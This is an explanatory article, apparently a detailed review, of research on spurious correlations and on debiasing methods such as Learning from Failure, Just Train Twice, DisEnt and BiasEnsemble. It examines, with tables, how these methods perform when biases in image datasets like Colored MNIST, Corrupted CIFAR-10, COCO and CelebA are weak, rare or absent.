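CelebA, a collection of portraits each labeled with 40 attributes, is the exception in the preprint. Kuang and colleagues plotted heavy makeup against gender, following an earlier debiasing paper. Most people with heavy makeup in the collection are women. A model that relies on gender makes more mistakes on men with heavy makeup and on women without it. They say this pair of attributes forms a diagonal distribution like those in the benchmarks, although in the caption to the same set of plots they describe the real datasets as unlike the benchmarks.

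Real data can therefore be diagonal without anyone designing it that way. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues points in the same direction, because every X-ray comes from some hospital. If Mount Sinai and the NIH had each supplied half of the images, their pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% would give magnitudes of 0.07 and 0.33. The prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 would then be 0.5, several times the figure for COCO or COMPAS. (The exact value depends on how many images each institution contributes.)

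Both cases weaken the general claim that bias is rare in real-world data. They are compatible with the narrower claim that a method should also work when bias is rare, since bias is rare in COCO.

### How the choice of attributes affects the result

The 40 attributes in CelebA form 780 possible pairs, and Kuang and colleagues plotted one of them, the makeup pair. In their training experiments they used hair colour and gender, as did Liu and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) uses smiling and gender, and reports an accuracy of 95.4% on smiling women but 70.1% on smiling men. Its experiments cover bias levels from 60% to 90%, and unfairness generally increases with the level. Each pair has its own table of counts, so the description of the makeup pair as diagonal does not carry over to these other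 pairs.

Several of the pairs in the comparison were already known examples of bias. Earlier research on image captions had reported the gender bias in COCO, and COMPAS was already a standard dataset in fairness research. Well-known biases are probably stronger than average, so if even these are weak or rare, most others in the same data may be too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to unnoticed biases, which can affect every image, as the difference between scanners did at Mount Sinai.

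Prevalence also depends on whether every sample has a meaningful value for the spurious attribute. Every portrait shows a person with a gender, and every outdoor bird photograph has a background. Most photographs have no skateboard, so a bias based on skateboards can have only a small prevalence unless their absence is also a strong clue. Researchers who study objects that are usually absent will therefore tend to find rarer biases than those who study hospitals or backgrounds.

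Even for the same pair, the result can change with the direction of prediction. In the invented skateboard collection, where the model had to predict gender, the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 was 2%. If the model instead has to detect skateboards in the same photographs, gender becomes the spurious attribute. A skateboard appears in 2% of all the photographs, 3.92% of those of men and 0.08% of those of women. The magnitude is 0.006 for men and 0.045 for women, both below 0.1, so neither is a biased feature and the prevalence falls to zero. At a threshold of 0.04, women would count as a biased feature, and the prevalence would rise to 50%.

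Because of these choices, a handful of pairs can't establish how biased real-world data is. To estimate that, researchers would need to draw attribute pairs systematically from many datasets and justify which attribute the model should predict in each. Kuang and colleagues did show, however, that the standard benchmarks cover a narrow range of what occurs in practice.

### Many clues in the same photographs

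Their analysis considers one spurious attribute at a time, but researchers studying gender in photographs have found many attributes that correlate with the same label.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four collections of real photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias in AI models: FACET, MIAP, PHASE and COCO-gender, which adds gender labels to part of COCO. They built on work by Meister and colleagues, who had found that colours and objects correlate with gender in COCO and in OpenImages, another large image collection. Images of women tended to have warmer tones than images of men.

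To test for such clues, Hirota and colleagues removed most of the information from each photograph and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remained. They prepared four versions:

- For colour, they shrank the image to 8 × 8 pixels.
- For lighting, they also shrank it and averaged the colour and brightness values in each patch.
- For objects, they replaced the image with a list of the objects that a detection program had found in it.
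- For background, they blacked out the region with the person.

They balanced the numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained each classifier five times with different random starting points and measured its accuracy on images not used in training.

| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
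| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects gave the most information in all four collections, and lighting gave almost none except in PHASE. The colour result for COCO-gender is less certain than the others because accuracy varied by 3.9 points between training runs and averaged only 6.3 points above chance.

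A single rare object could not produce these results. Suppose skateboards appeared in 8% of a gender-balanced collection, always with a man. A classifier that answered "man" for those images and "woman" for the rest would be right 58% of the time. Predicting gender from the object lists in COCO-gender was 76.3% accurate. If objects fully revealed a person's gender in some photographs and gave no clue in the others, the revealing photographs would have to make up about 53% of the collection to reach that accuracy. More likely, many objects each give a partial clue.

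Some of these clues come from people's appearance rather than the setting. Hirota and colleagues' example object list includes a skirt as well as a tennis racket and a ball, and the shrunken images preserve the colours of people's clothes. The background test contains fewer of these clues because people are blacked out, though the blacked-out area may still indicate something about a person's size or posture. Accuracies on this test were between 58.3% and 66.3%.

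Hirota and colleagues then tested whether these clues affect measurements of bias in vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input. They asked models about the people in the photographs, with questions such as whether the person was selfish or could become a teacher. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The bias score was the share of "Yes" answers for men minus the share for women. They calculated it for the original photographs and again after a small change, such as a shift in hue or a blurred background. In a separate check, the changes did not affect how human viewers perceived gender.

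Even weak changes to the images could alter the score considerably. Lightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 166% on COCO-gender. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 41% on FACET and InternVL-2.5-8B's by 49% on MIAP. Changes in lighting usually moved the score by less than 10%, which fits the finding that lighting was the weakest clue to gender.

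These percentages can exaggerate the effect because they are relative to the original score. Hirota and colleagues left out original gaps below half a percentage point, but a gap that grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points would still count as a change of 167%. Blurring a background also removes more information than changing the brightness, so the two tests differ in more than the strength of the correlation with gender. The results show that the scores depend on parts of the photograph other than the person, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the measured bias comes from those parts.

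Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark of photographs without such clues. Colours and backgrounds are hard to label fully and to balance between women and men, and image generators add their own biases. They recommend that researchers publish each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the surroundings change.

COCO also contains correlations unrelated to gender. In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025) found that 92.4% of COCO images with a kite also include people. Accuracy was 97.9% with people present and 94.7% without them. That gap of about three points is small compared with the 26 points the ordinary network lost on landbirds in Waterbirds. The 92.4% figure is the probability of the feature (people) given the class (kite), which can make a bias look stronger than it is. Still, Zhang and colleagues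 argue that real datasets contain many such correlations, while debiasing research concentrates on the most prominent ones.

A single photograph can contain many features that might be spuriously correlated with a class. *MAVias* (2025) describes a debiasing method that uses large pretrained models to list what is visible in each image and judge which items are relevant to the class. For one picture of a chihuahua, the list included a car, a driveway, grass, a leash, pavement and a yard. Any of these could correlate with a class in some dataset, but the list doesn't establish that any of them does.

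Researchers have made the same criticism of text benchmarks. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that real samples typically carry many biases at once, whereas earlier benchmarks put only one into each sample. They built a benchmark with several biases per sample and found that existing language models and debiasing methods did poorly on it. This is evidence that combined biases are difficult to handle, but it doesn't show how often they occur outside the benchmark, because the researchers added the biases themselves.

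Most samples in a dataset can carry a biased feature even when the prevalence for each attribute is low. Suppose a dataset had twenty unrelated attributes, each with a prevalence of 8%, the figure Kuang and colleagues report for skateboards in COCO. About 81% of the samples would then carry at least one biased feature, and a sample that was neutral for one attribute would often be aligned or conflicting for another.

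## How do methods that work without bias labels find the bias, and where does this break down?

Methods that train without bias labels usually rely on a second model. Developers train this *biased auxiliary model* to depend on the spurious feature as heavily as possible, so that it gets most bias-aligned samples right and most bias-conflicting samples wrong. They then use its errors as a substitute for the missing labels, training the model they intend to use on the same data but giving more weight to the samples the auxiliary model got wrong. Kuang and colleagues call this approach "debiasing with a biased auxiliary model" and find it in most methods of this kind.

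This approach works only if the auxiliary model learns the bias and little else. If it also learns to recognise the target, its errors no longer show which samples conflict with the bias.

### Learning from Failure

The earliest method that Kuang and colleagues place in this family comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. It trains the auxiliary network and the main network side by side, repeating three steps:

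1. Draw a small batch of training samples at random.
2. Update the auxiliary network with a loss that favours samples it already classifies well.
3. Update the main network with an ordinary loss, multiplied for each sample by a weight that depends on how both networks do on it.

The usual loss is *cross-entropy* (CE). If a network gives the correct label probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is near 0 when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Samples that the network gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on its next update.

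For the auxiliary network, Nam and colleagues wanted the reverse. They used *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), a loss that other researchers had proposed for training on data with wrong labels:

> GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

The setting q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Nam and colleagues used 0.7. The effect of q is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how much a sample changes the network's parameters:

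> gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of CE

With q at 0.7, a sample whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of the influence it would have under ordinary cross-entropy. At a probability of 0.1 it keeps 20%, and at 0.01 it keeps 4%. Suppose the network learns early on that most red digits are sixes. It soon gives the correct label a high probability for red sixes and a very low one for a red two. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the red two would train the network to use the digit's shape. GCE removes most of that influence, so the network continues to rely on colour.

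The weight for the main network compares the two networks' cross-entropy on the same sample x:

> W(x) = CE_b / (CE_b + CE_d)

Here CE_b is the loss of the biased auxiliary network and CE_d is the loss of the main network, which is meant to become debiased. The weight is between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when both networks have the same loss. The auxiliary network has almost no loss on a red six, so the weight is near 0, but it has a large loss on a red two, so the weight there is close to 1. Since losses fluctuate from step to step, Nam and colleagues calculate the weight from a running average of each sample's loss.

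The two networks diverged as intended on Colored MNIST. An ordinary network reached 100% accuracy on bias-aligned images and about 50% on bias-conflicting ones. The auxiliary network also reached 100% on the aligned images but was close to random guessing on the conflicting ones, which suggests it had learned colour and almost nothing about shape. The main network scored about 80% on both.

Nam and colleagues also tried the method with an auxiliary network trained using ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows the main model's accuracy on test images in which the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. In both training sets, 99% of the images were bias-aligned.

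| Training method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one network | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| Learning from Failure, auxiliary trained with ordinary cross-entropy | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| Learning from Failure, auxiliary trained with GCE | 74.0% | 41.4% |

Without GCE, the method gained nothing on Colored MNIST and little on Corrupted CIFAR-10, even though both benchmarks are severely biased. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary network, which partly learns the target as well as the bias when it is trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

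### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice keeps the auxiliary model from learning too much by stopping its training early, without a special loss. In each epoch, or pass through the data, the second model then trains several times on each example the auxiliary model misclassified and once on every other example. Liu and colleagues found that this worked well on Waterbirds when the auxiliary model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and that accuracy in the worst group dropped with fewer or more. A network that trains for too long can fit every example, which leaves no errors for the second model to train on more often.

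The list of errors stays fixed while the second model trains. When Liu and colleagues instead updated it every 10 or 20 epochs from the second model's mistakes, worst-group accuracy was below 78%, compared with 86.7% for the standard method.

Liu and colleagues also used the bias labels to check what the first model had got wrong. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. For each group, they report the ratio of its share of the errors to its share of the training set. Multiplying this ratio by the group's share of the training set gives its approximate share of the errors.

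| Group | Share of training set | Frequency among errors, relative to training set | Approximate share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.92 times | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.97 times | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.40 times | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.02 times | 1% |

On Waterbirds, more than half of the first model's errors were bias-aligned, although the method treats errors as a sign that a sample is bias-conflicting. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model misses waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare in the dataset. Removing these errors from the error list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success on Waterbirds may come from correcting the imbalance between the two kinds of bird.

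The errors were much less useful for finding the worst group on MultiNLI, the language dataset in which negation words are correlated with contradiction. That group made up 1.0% of the training set and only 2.2% of the errors, so almost all of the extra weight went to other groups. In Kuang and colleagues' comparison, MultiNLI, unlike Waterbirds, didn't resemble the benchmarks' diagonal pattern.

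### DisEnt and BiasEnsemble

Two later methods keep the weights from Learning from Failure and change other parts of the recipe.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes DisEnt to address the shortage of samples that conflict with the bias. If only 1% of the images are conflicting, the main model keeps seeing the same few and may memorise them. The researchers tested this on Colored MNIST by varying how many different conflicting images were available and how often the model saw them. Accuracy was 67.2% when conflicting images filled half of every batch but came from a dataset where they made up 1%. It was 78.0% when they filled only 1% of each batch but came from a dataset where they made up 5%, so having more distinct conflicting images helped more than showing them more often.

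DisEnt creates variety by recombining images inside the network. It trains two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, one to capture the target and the other to capture the bias. Two classifiers each receive both lists. As in Learning from Failure, the bias side trains with GCE and the target side with weighted cross-entropy. After a while, the method starts swapping the bias lists between images in a batch. The shape of a red six might then be paired with the colour of a blue two, and the target classifier has to predict "six" and the bias classifier "two". Most of these combinations act as new conflicting samples, with shapes taken from the plentiful aligned images. Swapping has to wait until the encoders have partly separated shape from colour, because before that the mixtures are mostly noise.

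BiasEnsemble changes the data on which the auxiliary model trains. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park et al., 2022) compared the auxiliary model in Learning from Failure, which is trained with GCE, with one trained directly on the bias labels. The GCE model was less biased, even though only 1% of the training images were conflicting. It also produced a smaller gap between the weights of aligned and conflicting samples, which made the main model less accurate.

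Their remedy is to remove the conflicting samples before training the auxiliary model. They first briefly train several biased models with GCE, each from a different random start. A model votes against a sample if it gives the correct label a probability below a set threshold, and the method discards any sample that a majority votes against. Several models are better than one because a bias can have many visible signs. In portraits, one model recognised gender mainly from lips and another from hairstyle. The auxiliary model then trains on the remaining samples, while the main model still trains on the full training set.

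### When does a network learn the bias first?

All four methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature before the target. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the target and spurious attributes in their datasets. In a dataset where colour was correlated with digit, a network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on unbiased test images, compared with 96.4% after unbiased training. A network trained to name the colour reached 99.97%, practically the same as after unbiased training. The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it hurt accuracy only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the target.

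The training curves differed in the same way. When the network had to name the digit, its loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while its loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only later. When it had to name the colour, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

Ease of learning and strength of correlation can push a network toward different features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable, and made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale in the input. They measured over-reliance on the shortcut by comparing each trained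 network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in images where the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features. An image-recognition network relied too much on the shape that covered more pixels, even if its colour was less reliable. They suggest that this may be why networks often use backgrounds, which tend to be larger than the objects in front of them.

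A network may therefore still learn a weak correlation first, but this is less likely than with a strong one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. In a test on Waterbirds, a network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly. The large number of landbirds also acted as a shortcut, which fits the errors that Liu and colleagues found on waterbirds over water.

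Hermann and colleagues generated data in which every sample had both features. They varied how strong and how easy the shortcut was, but not how many samples contained it.

### Why bias-neutral samples mislead the auxiliary model

Kuang and colleagues argue that bias-aligned samples get a low loss for two reasons. They are easy, and in the benchmarks they also make up most of the data, so the auxiliary model trains on them far more often than on other samples. When the bias is rare, aligned samples are still easy, but most of the training samples are neutral, and the model can classify those correctly only by learning the target.

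They test this with a distribution they call *high magnitude, low prevalence* (HMLP). In its Colored MNIST version, only one of the ten colours is tied to a digit. Suppose the colour is red, the digit is six, and 98% of red images show a six. If all colours and digits are equally common, 1,000 training images would include 98 red sixes, 2 red images of other digits, and 900 images in other colours, which are the neutral samples.

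A simple calculation shows why the auxiliary model behaves differently on this data. The lowest average cross-entropy a model can reach from colour alone is the conditional entropy of the digit given the colour. The table gives this entropy for HMLP, for the usual benchmark pattern of high magnitude and high prevalence (HMHP), and for low magnitude and low prevalence (LMLP), again assuming that all colours are equally common and so are all digits.

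| Distribution | Link between colour and digit | Lowest loss from colour alone |
|---|---|---|
| HMHP | Ten colours, each 98% reliable | 0.14 |
| LMLP | Ten colours, each 50% reliable | 1.79 |
| HMLP | One colour, 98% reliable | 2.00 |
| Unbiased | None | 2.30 |

Under HMHP, using colour alone cuts the loss by 94% compared with random guessing, so the auxiliary model can improve little by also learning the digits' shapes. Under HMLP, colour cuts the loss by only 13%, so almost all further improvement has to come from the shapes, which are the target.

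GCE doesn't prevent this, because it mainly reduces the influence of samples that the auxiliary model gets confidently wrong. A model that relies only on colour would give the correct label of a red two a probability of about 0.002, and GCE would cut that image's influence to 1.4% of the usual amount. For a blue three, the colour would make only six unlikely, so the model would give each of the other nine digits a probability of about 0.11. The blue three would keep 21% of its influence, about fifteen times the share that the red two keeps. This share rises further as the model starts to recognise threes.

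The next table shows what happens to the weights in Learning from Failure. The losses of the colour-only model follow from the HMLP percentages. The other losses are invented for illustration, with the main model's loss set to 1.0 for every image.

| Image | Kind | Loss if auxiliary knows only colour | Weight | Loss if auxiliary has also learned shapes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red six | Aligned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
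| Red two | Conflicting | 6.1 | 0.86 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Blue three | Neutral | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If the auxiliary model relied only on colour, the blue three would get a high weight, as it should, because it shows what a three looks like without a colour that gives the answer away. Once the auxiliary model has learned shapes, the same image gets a weight of 0.09, almost as low as a bias-aligned image would get. Aligned samples are meant to get low weights because they teach the main model to rely on colour. Neutral samples like the blue three don't teach it that, and they make up 90% of the data under HMLP.

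The size of the damage is harder to work out from these weights. In the example, the 900 neutral images would still supply most of the total weight because there are so many of them, but their weights probably wouldn't all fall equally. The auxiliary model learns clearly written digits first, so these would lose the most weight, and the main model would then learn mainly from unusual examples, such as badly written or mislabelled digits. If the weights did fall equally, the main effect might be slower training.

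The other methods are exposed to this problem in different ways. DisEnt applies the same weights to its original and swapped samples, so a neutral image with a low weight has little influence in either case. BiasEnsemble removes samples that are difficult for its first models, but neutral images that these models classify with confidence would stay in the auxiliary model's training data. Just Train Twice never reduces an example's weight below what it would be in ordinary training, so neutral samples lose influence only relative to misclassified ones. This makes it less vulnerable in principle.

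### What the recorded weights show

Kuang and colleagues tested their explanation by recording the average weight that existing methods gave to aligned, conflicting and neutral samples during training on the HMLP version of Colored MNIST. The methods gave neutral samples little weight, consistent with the explanation. They conclude that this low weight causes the methods to fail on data with rare biases, where the methods were less accurate than ordinary training.

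The record alone shows only that low weights and low accuracy occur together. A second comparison provides stronger evidence. Kuang and colleagues kept Learning from Failure's weighting formula but damaged the shapes of the digits in the auxiliary model's training images, so that the model could learn little except colour. The weights of the neutral samples rose considerably, and so did the main model's accuracy. This supports the claim that the trouble starts when the auxiliary model learns the target. However, the change affects the weights of all samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the neutral ones.

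Neutral samples are harder to identify in the LMLP distribution, where every colour is equally biased, so Kuang and colleagues built a variant in which five of the ten colours each predict a digit with 50% reliability and the other five are not tied to any digit. In this variant too, damaging the target feature raised the weights of neutral samples on both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Even under HMLP, whether a colour counts as "neutral" depends on the threshold. If all colours are equally common and all digits are equally common, nearly all sixes are red, so any other colour is good evidence against a six. By the KL formula, each of the nine "neutral" colours then has a magnitude of 0.29, above the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues used for COCO and COMPAS. An auxiliary model can also learn this clue, but it still needs the shapes to tell the other nine digits apart.

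## What happens when these methods are tested on weak, rare or absent biases?

If auxiliary models learn the target whenever the bias is of little use for predicting it, methods that depend on them should do worse when the bias is weak, rare or absent. To test this, Kuang and colleagues built several versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 that differ only in how the colours, or the types of image damage, relate to the classes. All four debiasing methods they tried beat ordinary training on the severely biased versions but did worse than ordinary training on every other version.

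### The test distributions

For each version, Kuang and colleagues choose how many of the ten colours or types of damage to link to a class and how reliable each link is. In their Colored MNIST, the colour fills the background. An image in a linked colour shows the associated digit with the chosen probability, and the other nine digits are equally likely to appear otherwise. Images in the unlinked colours have the mix of digits that makes all ten equally common overall.

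The table gives the settings and the resulting shares of the training set, assuming all colours are equally common. Only the linked colours count as biased features.

| Distribution | Linked colours | Reliability of each link | Aligned | Conflicting | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMHP (high magnitude, high prevalence) | 10 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| HMLP (high magnitude, low prevalence) | 1 | 98% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 90% |
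| LMLP (low magnitude, low prevalence) | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Unbiased | 0 | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

MNIST has 60,000 training images. A version that used all of them would contain 1,200 conflicting images under HMHP but only 120 under HMLP.

In the test set, each digit appears about equally often in every colour. Under HMLP, this makes about 90% of the test images neutral, 9% conflicting and 1% aligned, so average accuracy is mostly accuracy on neutral images.

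### Why a rare class can make a bias rare

Kuang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence in real data. They consider two classes and two spurious features, each associated with a different class. Their first proof shows that both features can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as its class. Their second shows that, even then, the magnitude of the more common feature's bias shrinks as the classes become more unequal in size.

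Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and 1% of X-rays carry a certain mark. If 90.1% of patients with the mark are ill, then 99.9% of those without it are healthy. The mark's presence has a magnitude of 2.23, but its absence has one of only 0.014, because 99% of all patients are healthy. Only the mark's presence exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1%.

Now suppose half of the patients are ill, half of the X-rays carry the mark, and each feature predicts its class with 95% reliability. The simpler measure that Kuang and colleagues use in their proofs gives this link the same strength as the one in the first example. But both features now have a magnitude of 0.83, and the prevalence is 1.

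Many real classification tasks involve a rare class, so the argument gives some reason to test methods on rare biases. However, only a large class imbalance produces the effect. In Waterbirds, only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, yet both backgrounds still exceed the threshold of 0.1. HMLP has low prevalence because its designers left nine colours unlinked, not because of class imbalance, as all ten digits are equally common.

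### Results on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10

For Colored MNIST, Kuang and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, starting from random parameters. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and used each debiasing method's default settings from its original paper. They combined BiasEnsemble with both Learning from Failure and DisEnt.

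The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, as reported in the third version of the preprint (March 2025). The unbiased columns show average accuracy instead, because unbiased data has no bias-conflicting images.

| Method | MNIST: HMHP | MNIST: HMLP | MNIST: LMLP | MNIST: unbiased | CIFAR: HMHP | CIFAR: HMLP | CIFAR: LMLP | CIFAR: unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 48.5% | 85.2% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 29.4% | 55.9% | 62.5% | 67.9% |
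| Learning from Failure | 65.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 35.3% | 47.7% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| DisEnt | 68.3% | 66.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 36.0% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 66.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 31.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| DisEnt with BiasEnsemble | 67.5% | 77.6% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 56.6% | 58.6% |

On Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure scored 17 points higher than ordinary training under HMHP, but 27 points lower under HMLP and 23 points lower under LMLP. There were only three runs, but these differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most about 4 points for either method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure scored 6 points higher than ordinary training under HMHP and about 8 points lower under both HMLP and LMLP.

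Ordinary training did far better under HMLP than under HMHP, even though HMLP has only a tenth as many conflicting images. Under HMLP the network has to learn the digits' shapes to classify the neutral images, and it can then use them on the conflicting images too. The rare bias still did some harm. Accuracy on conflicting images was 9 points lower than ordinary training achieved on unbiased data for Colored MNIST, and 12 points lower for Corrupted CIFAR-10. Debiasing therefore had room to help, but all four methods reduced accuracy on conflicting images further.

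BiasEnsemble considerably reduced the accuracy losses on Colored MNIST. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the method already being designed to make the auxiliary model rely more on the bias. It did not help on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where adding it to Learning from Failure lowered accuracy under LMLP from 55.0% to 52.1%.

The results on unbiased data matter most for practical use, because developers without bias labels often don't know whether their data is biased. On unbiased data, Learning from Failure was less accurate than ordinary training by 24 points on Colored MNIST and 16 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy on Colored MNIST stayed between 63% and 70% under all four distributions, while ordinary training ranged from 53% to 94%. The method was worth using only where ordinary training did very badly.

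### Losses on bias-aligned images

Debiasing can reduce accuracy on aligned images, which measuring accuracy only on conflicting images would miss. Under HMLP on Colored MNIST, an ordinary network recognised 99.3% of the aligned images, which pair a digit with its linked colour, while DisEnt with BiasEnsemble recognised 41.8%. Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble averaged 57.7%, but its results varied by 32 points between runs.

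The main models had probably learned to use the colour in reverse. If red is the colour linked to six, most of the red images with high weights show other digits, so a model trained on them can learn to treat red as evidence against a six. Red sixes make up only 1% of the balanced test set, so misclassifying them barely affects average accuracy. These errors would matter much more in practice if the data resembled the training set, where red sixes make up 9.8% of the images.

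Learning from Failure showed a milder version of the same problem under HMHP, with 57.2% accuracy on aligned images and 65.6% on conflicting ones.

Such losses would be hard to catch by testing on held-out data with the same mix of images as the training set, because accuracy on that data can also fall when the method helps. Under LMLP, where half of the images are aligned and half conflicting, the group accuracies imply a fall from about 94% with ordinary training to 74% with Learning from Failure. Under HMHP, where 98% of the images are aligned and the method helps, they imply a larger fall, from about 99% to 57%. Without bias labels, a developer can't tell whether a fall in held-out accuracy comes from removing a bias or simply from a worse model.

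### Could the training set-up explain the losses?

Some of the losses may come from how Kuang and colleagues ran the methods. Nam and colleagues, who introduced Learning from Failure, reported that it averaged 74.0% accuracy on Colored MNIST when 99% of the training images were aligned. Kuang and colleagues got 64.6% with the same method when 98% were aligned, which should be slightly easier. The gain over ordinary training was also smaller, at 11 points compared with 24. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain was under 4 points, compared with 19 in the original paper.

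The two teams built their datasets differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they raise the possibility that the method underperformed in the new experiments, even on the kind of bias it was designed for. The default settings are another reason for caution, because the developers chose them for severely biased benchmarks. Settings suited to a weak bias might reduce the losses, but they would be hard to find without bias labels, for the reason just given.

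All four methods also use the weighting formula from Learning from Failure, so their results are not four independent confirmations that auxiliary models fail on rare or weak biases. Just Train Twice, which never lowers a sample's weight below its usual value, appears only in the preprint's tests on other datasets.

### Varying the strength and number of links

Kuang and colleagues also changed the bias gradually on Colored MNIST. In one series of experiments, they varied the reliability of the links as a stand-in for magnitude. The accuracy of Learning from Failure rose as the links became more reliable, then fell when they became extremely reliable.

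A stronger bias makes the auxiliary model's errors more informative, so the main model should become more accurate as its training data becomes more biased, although this is unusual for a model. Accuracy probably falls when the links are almost perfect because few conflicting images remain for the main model to learn from, a shortage that DisEnt tries to address.

In another series they varied the number of linked colours from one (HMLP) to ten (HMHP). Learning from Failure generally became more accurate as more colours were linked. Its accuracy on conflicting images rose from 58.0% with one linked colour to 65.6% with ten, while that of ordinary training fell from 85.2% to 48.5%. Learning from Failure must therefore overtake ordinary training somewhere in between.

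These experiments support the claim about prevalence better than a comparison of separate datasets would, because the digits and the network stay the same. They don't isolate prevalence completely, because adding linked colours also increases the share of conflicting images in the training set from 0.2% to 2%, and this alone could help the method.

### Is the weak bias in LMLP really rare?

The name "low magnitude, low prevalence" (LMLP) conflicts with the preprint's definitions. At the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues used to describe COCO and COMPAS, LMLP has a prevalence of 1, so it would combine low magnitude with high prevalence, which they say is impossible.

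Their claim holds only if the threshold for counting a feature as biased is also the boundary between low and high magnitude, because then no low-magnitude feature can count toward prevalence. With a lower threshold, a dataset can easily have many weakly biased features, and LMLP is an example.

Kuang and colleagues' LMLP′ variant has five linked and five unlinked colours. Again counting only linked colours as biased, a quarter of the images are aligned, a quarter are conflicting and half are neutral.

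The next table applies the preprint's formula to all four biased distributions, assuming that colours and digits are equally common.

| Distribution | Magnitude of linked colours | Magnitude of unlinked colours | Prevalence at 0.1 | Prevalence at 0.3 | Prevalence at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMHP | 3.20 | None present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HMLP | 3.20 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LMLP | 0.37 | None present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
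| LMLP′ | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, all four distributions have a prevalence of 1, because even an unlinked colour is evidence against the linked digits. The names HMHP, HMLP and LMLP are all accurate only if the threshold is between 0.37 and 3.20. But at any threshold in that range, every sample in LMLP′ is neutral, not just half of them.

In COMPAS, about 85% of the people have a racial category with a magnitude below 0.1. Every image in LMLP has a colour with more than three times that magnitude. The bias in LMLP is therefore weak compared with the biases in the benchmarks, but stronger and more widespread than the one Kuang and colleagues measured in COMPAS. This difference doesn't change the measured accuracies, but it does affect what we can conclude from them about real data.

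The treatment of unlinked colours also hides some of the harm under HMLP. If red is linked to six, sixes in other colours make up only 0.2% of the training images but about 9% of the test images, and the preprint counts them as neutral. Ordinary training gave 90.3% accuracy on neutral images. If that network recognised the other nine digits in those images as well as a network trained on unbiased data recognised digits, it got only about 56% of these sixes right. A network that had learned to rule out six whenever a digit wasn't red would make this kind of mistake.

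### What explains the failure under LMLP?

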